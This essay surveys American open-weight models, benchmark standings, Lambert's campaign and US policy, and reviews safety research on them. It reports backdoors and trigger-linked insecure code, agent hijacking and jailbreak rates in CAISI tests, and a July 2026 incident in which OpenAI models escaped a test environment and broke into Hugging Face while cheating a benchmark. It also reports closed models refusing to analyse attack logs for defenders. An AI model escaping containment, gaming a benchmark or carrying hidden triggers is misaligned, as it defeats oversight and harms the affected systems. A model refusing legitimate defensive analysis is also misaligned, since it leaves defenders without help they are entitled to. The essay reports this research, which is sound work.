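Ergo scores 38 on the latest version of the Artificial Analysis index. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's best model 32 each. The best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. Ergo would have ranked second among the open models on that list, whereas in August 2025 Chinese models held the top three places. Lambert called Ergo's position the best an American open-weight model had held "in a while".

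Amazon (2026) published a more detailed comparison when Ergo launched. Artificial Analysis ran the first two tests below, which cover office work. The second test's score is a relative rating, not a percentage. The third test consists of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, and Amazon itself ran it on the open models.

| Model | AutomationBench-AA (%) | AA-Briefcase (rating) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (%) |
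|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 76.4 | 1783 | 65.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 73.3 | 1672 | 63.3 |
| Ergo | 70.0 | 1615 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 62.2 | 1498 | 36.9 |
| Muse Spark Open | 49.7 | 1281 | 5.1 |
| Beam | 48.5 | 976 | 4.5 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 45.6 | 1527 | 12.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.0 | 879 | 0.0 |

Ergo beats GLM-5.3 on eleven of the twelve tests that Amazon reports, but it beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on only four. Three of those four are Amazon's private tests, which draw on work inside the company. Kimi wins eight of the nine public tests. Amazon argues that private tests are the most objective because their data stays out of training. This protects against memorised answers, but Amazon also chose the tasks, which may resemble the work it built Ergo to do.

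The other American models are further behind. Reflection had far more money than the ATOM essay asked for, so Beam's results suggest that money is not the only obstacle. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest of Nvidia's comparatively open models, comes last on all three tests. Its score of zero may partly reflect a poor fit with Amazon's test software, though it scored almost as low on AutomationBench-AA.

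The leading American open model has also changed quickly. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta advertised its model as the best American one. Inkling 2 Small came out three weeks later, and Lambert counts it as the top American open model before Ergo. Meta had made its model easy to build on, with code for running it efficiently and training it further, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains.

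How far the open models trail the closed ones depends heavily on the test. On 24 October Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Three days later Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, on which Astra led Kimi 57 to 46. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one had widened from 3 points to 12.

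The models had not changed. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) attributes the jump to the index replacing public questions with private ones and giving more weight to long practical tasks. Open models may do relatively well on public questions because their developers train for them, or closed models may be better at long tasks. The change of index doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the August 2025 rankings the campaign relied on may have made open models look closer to the frontier than they were.

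### Did the campaign cause any of this?

There is no good evidence that Lambert's campaign brought about the open-model efforts that followed it. OpenAI had announced its plan for an open-weight model in March 2025, months before the ATOM essay. Lambert said that Ergo "totally came out of nowhere", which suggests that his campaign did not prompt it. He pointed to commercial motives. Amazon and Nvidia both sell computing, and cheap, good models increase the demand for it. Lambert also said that Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about depending on China in the long term.

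That worry is close to Lambert's own argument, so he read the market well, whether or not he influenced it. The supply of open models from China was also becoming less certain. When Arcee released a reasoning version of Trinity, VentureBeat noted that Chinese companies had begun moving back towards closed models.

Lambert left Ai2 in 2026, became an adviser to Arcee and founded Trillium Labs. Trillium's Hugging Face page lists it as a nonprofit and, in spring 2026, showed one team member. His role at Arcee gives him an interest in one of the companies whose models he ranks.

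Lambert also expects less of open models than the essay's talk of the best models in the world suggests. When he was at Ai2, Turing Post introduced an interview with him by saying that he doesn't believe open models will ever catch up with closed ones. He values them because they drive research that companies are unlikely to do.

That research is getting more expensive. In November, as Trillium's executive director, Lambert gave a talk at Cornell titled *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026). He warned that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly moving out of reach for most researchers, and compared the situation to early 2023, when the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, was becoming too expensive for them. He called the problem solvable with "a lot of funding and commitment".

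## Open weights and safety: the arguments around the campaign

Lambert gave safety little space when he launched the campaign. In the ATOM essay on Interconnects, he mentioned backdoors and censorship in Chinese models, but not what criminals might do with a powerful American model. He came closest to addressing such misuse when he praised the AI Action Plan for a vision in which the benefits "far outweigh the current measured risks".

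Misuse was easier to leave out of the case for open models in August 2025 than a year later. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every model publicly tested on CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark, still scored zero at the end of 2025.

### Are Chinese models a security risk?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a developer trains into a model on purpose, such as writing flawed code for a particular customer. Nobody had publicly documented one in a major Chinese model by August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), a summary of reporting by Rest of World.

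The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, did find other weaknesses when it tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Agents running on the most secure of the three were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These faults are serious, but any criminal can exploit them, and they don't suggest deliberate sabotage.

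They also aren't common to all Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, which was made by Zhipu, now called Z.ai. It also resisted new, automated attacks for longer than the other open models CAISI tested, though not for as long as the closed American ones.

Chinese models do censor their answers, but unevenly. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Further training can remove some of the censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model made from it that said the evidence showed they existed.

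The findings about insecure code come closest to the fear of backdoors. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on fifty coding tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer, five times each. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike advertised this as an increase of "up to 50%", but the difference is about eight percentage points, and it is one of the more striking results among the 121 descriptions. CrowdStrike's researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had intended this. They suspected that training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line had also taught it to associate certain groups with bad things.

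In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton reported a similar effect when users said they worked for the US government. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reports significantly worse code from all four Chinese models it covers. But the figures Fox News printed vary widely, with 130% more vulnerabilities for Qwen, 20% for MiniMax, 5% for DeepSeek and no real change for Kimi. If Beijing had ordered Chinese developers to sabotage American code, we would expect the four models' results to be more alike. Qwen's result still needs an explanation, and a government contractor has good reason to avoid the model until someone finds one.

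None of these tests can prove that a model has no backdoor, because testers can't try every possible trigger. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, a comment on a post by Lambert, traced the problem to training data that outsiders can't inspect. But they can't inspect the data behind gpt-oss or Ergo either. The worry about backdoors is therefore a better argument for fully open models, like Olmo, than for American ones.

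### The case against releasing powerful weights

A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, ban customers, repair safeguards and, if necessary, switch the model off. It permanently gives up these options if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the files to a private machine and train away the model's refusals. If the company has misjudged the danger, it can't correct the mistake. The model may also become more dangerous after release, as people build better tools around it.

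The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this argument in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which calls the risk from highly capable hacking models "persistent and irreversible". It also credits open models with real benefits and does not call for a ban. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of 24 July 2026, defends open weights but grants that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

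Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds the same view and worries most about biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. This is his answer to the claim that open models help defenders as much as attackers. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in a day, but vaccinating a country takes much longer.

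In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The test shows that K3 can attack a small, poorly defended business once someone has given it a way in, but it doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-run bank, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

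Amodei wants the government to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to exempt weaker ones such as those from universities. He does not ask for a ban on open weights, but the tests might still favor closed models. Suppose that an open model and a closed one are both very good at hacking. Only the closed model's developer can promise to monitor its customers. If such promises counted toward passing, the closed model would pass and the open one would fail. Amodei says that testing should determine whether open models carry more risk, but that doesn't settle what happens to those that fail.

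Officials who want to restrict Chinese models cite censorship, possible backdoors and the copying of American technology. Most of these objections would not apply to an American open model, but Amodei's worry about misuse would apply in full. He also argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Lambert agrees with him on this point.

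Few safety organisations campaign against open weights, either. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the safety community, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that most of these organisations had stayed quietly neutral, and that he knew of none that had made the issue central to its work. A few had proposed policies that would end open weights, but they treated this as a side effect.

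### Lambert's replies after Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it to only a few partners. Some commentators warned that an open version would follow before the world had repaired its software. Lambert answered them the same week in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published on Interconnects. He pointed out that people had raised similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both had passed. But those models were much weaker, so the earlier alarms provide little evidence about Mythos.

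His main reply was that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities. He called this delay "a total blessing" because society can watch the frontier and prepare while open models remain useful. Three months later, AISI found a smaller gap in hacking. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched one released less than seven months earlier. This gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap in general ability may be wider, since in April CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

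AISI cautioned that its results don't predict how soon an open model will match Mythos, which was an unusually large jump. Even a six-month gap may give most hospitals and small companies little time to protect themselves. When a developer restricts its best hacking model to a few partners, these organisations can't use it to find their own flaws. They have to wait for the partners to find the flaws, for suppliers to write fixes and for their own staff to install them.

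Lambert also argued that such a model would be too expensive for most attackers to run. He guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion weights and would need around 100 H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. The chip count is plausible, since at one byte per weight the model would take up 8,000 gigabytes, the combined memory of 100 H100s. The expense would stop a teenager from running it, as he said, but a government or a successful ransomware gang can afford $300,000 a month.

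Smaller models cost less to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed, so the same calculation gives 35 chips and about $3,500 a day. An attacker who uses a hosting company doesn't need to rent chips. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models. Hosting companies can provide some protection by watching for abuse, but the price provides very little.

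Lambert's argument about research is stronger. He wrote that the world can't depend on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure, and that open models near the danger level let outsiders judge for themselves. In CrowdStrike's study, for example, researchers ran R1 outside DeepSeek's service and could read the model's reasoning. They saw it plan an answer to a request involving Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and then refuse at the last moment, so the censorship was in the weights.

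Defenders against cyberattacks sometimes need open models too. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models it could run itself. The incident also shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model harmless.

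But governments have tested closed models with some safeguards switched off, so outsiders can study a model without its weights being published. Developers could offer universities similar access. Independent researchers would then need the company's permission, which is a real loss, though it has to be weighed against giving everyone else the same model.

Lambert acknowledged that hacking might be "a red line" beyond which releasing a language model becomes "morally grey". He wanted researchers to measure how well open models keep up in hacking specifically. If they do keep up, and defenders gain little from their head start, he was willing to consider regulating particular abilities, which puts him closer to Amodei than their later quarrel suggests.

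### Waiting for the first attack

Alexander expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually, but he wouldn't put political effort into a ban now. He argues that governments rarely prepare for disasters and usually overreact after the first one. He expects criminals to use open models to hack companies and cause billions of dollars in damage, and politicians to act long before the internet collapses. Similarly, he argues that AI will make biological attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A small attack should therefore give warning of a large one.

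The best objection, which he raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no small attack before a large one. Another problem is that a ban after the first attack would stop the next model but leave every copy of the current one in circulation. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if we can tolerate the risks of the last model released before the ban. We may well be able to for hacking, but assuming so for biology is a much bigger gamble.

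### Can developers make open models safer?

One promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They first removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. A search for suspicious terms flagged documents, and a classifier then judged which to remove. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

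The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than Kimi K3, so we don't know how well the method would work at that size.

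Filtering training data helps less against hacking. Lambert suspects that most of Mythos's hacking skill came from being extremely good at programming, and a developer can't filter out programming without ruining the model. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as another possible approach.

Developers can at least test for the worst case. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. This is a fairer test of an open model than checking whether it refuses harmful requests, because attackers will remove the refusals. CAISI left them in place when it tested GLM-5.2, so it describes its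 misuse results as a lower bound.

### Distillation and the forecast of a ban

On 12 July, in *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) predicted that within six months Washington would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model clearly better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He had some reason to worry, since in June the government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models.

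He placed much of the blame on Anthropic's complaints about distillation. Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of buying access to Claude in bulk and training their own models on its answers. Lambert called Anthropic's campaign regulatory capture, meaning the company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors. He argued that Anthropic was in effect asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open models, and that a company with such powerful technology should be able to secure its own service.

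Amodei published his reasons two weeks later. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies get around some American restrictions on chips. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, and he fears what the Chinese government would do with such models whether or not anyone releases the weights. He wants tighter chip controls, mandatory testing and action against large-scale distillation, and says that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

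Lambert's charge is too strong, because Amodei rejects the ban that Lambert says Amodei wants. But Anthropic would profit if Chinese competitors got worse, and its national security argument doesn't remove that interest. Lambert's point about securing the service is only half right. A company that sells answers to the public can't easily tell ordinary customers from those copying its model, though it can make copying harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so in October by preventing users from editing the record of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning.

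Supporters of open models have interests too. In his post *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, lists Nvidia and academics like himself among the interested parties. He also writes that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models depend partly on training that the closed companies paid for, and it isn't clear who would pay if those companies stopped.

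### What Washington did

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement was voluntary (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order also set up a clearinghouse through which companies and officials could find and fix software flaws, which is one way to use the gap between open and closed models. The order didn't make clear how the reviews would treat open models. At a White House meeting a week later, a representative of Reflection AI argued for exemptions based on capability.

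In July Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models, and reports spread that officials were considering restrictions. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists trade blocklists, security warnings and an executive order on open models among the ideas under discussion. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), K3's debut prompted the industry letter. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Arcee and Lambert's own Interconnects, but not Anthropic.

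The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions", to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and not to treat all distillation as theft. They also claimed that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety, since more people can find and fix a model's faults. Lambert had made the same claim in June with Kevin Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an opinion piece that several media outlets had turned down. The comparison with open-source software is imperfect, because Linux users install the new version when a programmer fixes a flaw, while an attacker who has an unsafe model has no reason to replace it.

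On 4 August officials presented the review framework to AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so these details come from people who knew of it. If they are right, the government chose to exempt open models even though developers can't withdraw them after release the way they can withdraw closed ones. One defence is that open American models were weaker at the time. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that they might face review later if their abilities jumped.

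This was nearly the opposite of what Lambert had forecast. The letter may have helped, but Ramkumar reported that officials had finished the framework only days before they presented it, and nothing public shows what changed their minds, if anything did. The exemption also wasn't a policy of support. Later that month the White House published a technology strategy that doesn't list open weights among its AI priorities, as *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out.

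By mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, or issued a broad policy on distillation. Zhou describes a narrower approach that includes bans on government purchases of Chinese models. Lambert had expected the first measures to look like this, but feared they would lead to more.

Lambert's six-month forecast ends on 12 January 2027. In early December it looked wrong, at least for American models. Moonshot had released K3's weights over the summer, and Amazon had just released Ergo. Both models were above the level at which he had expected Washington to step in.
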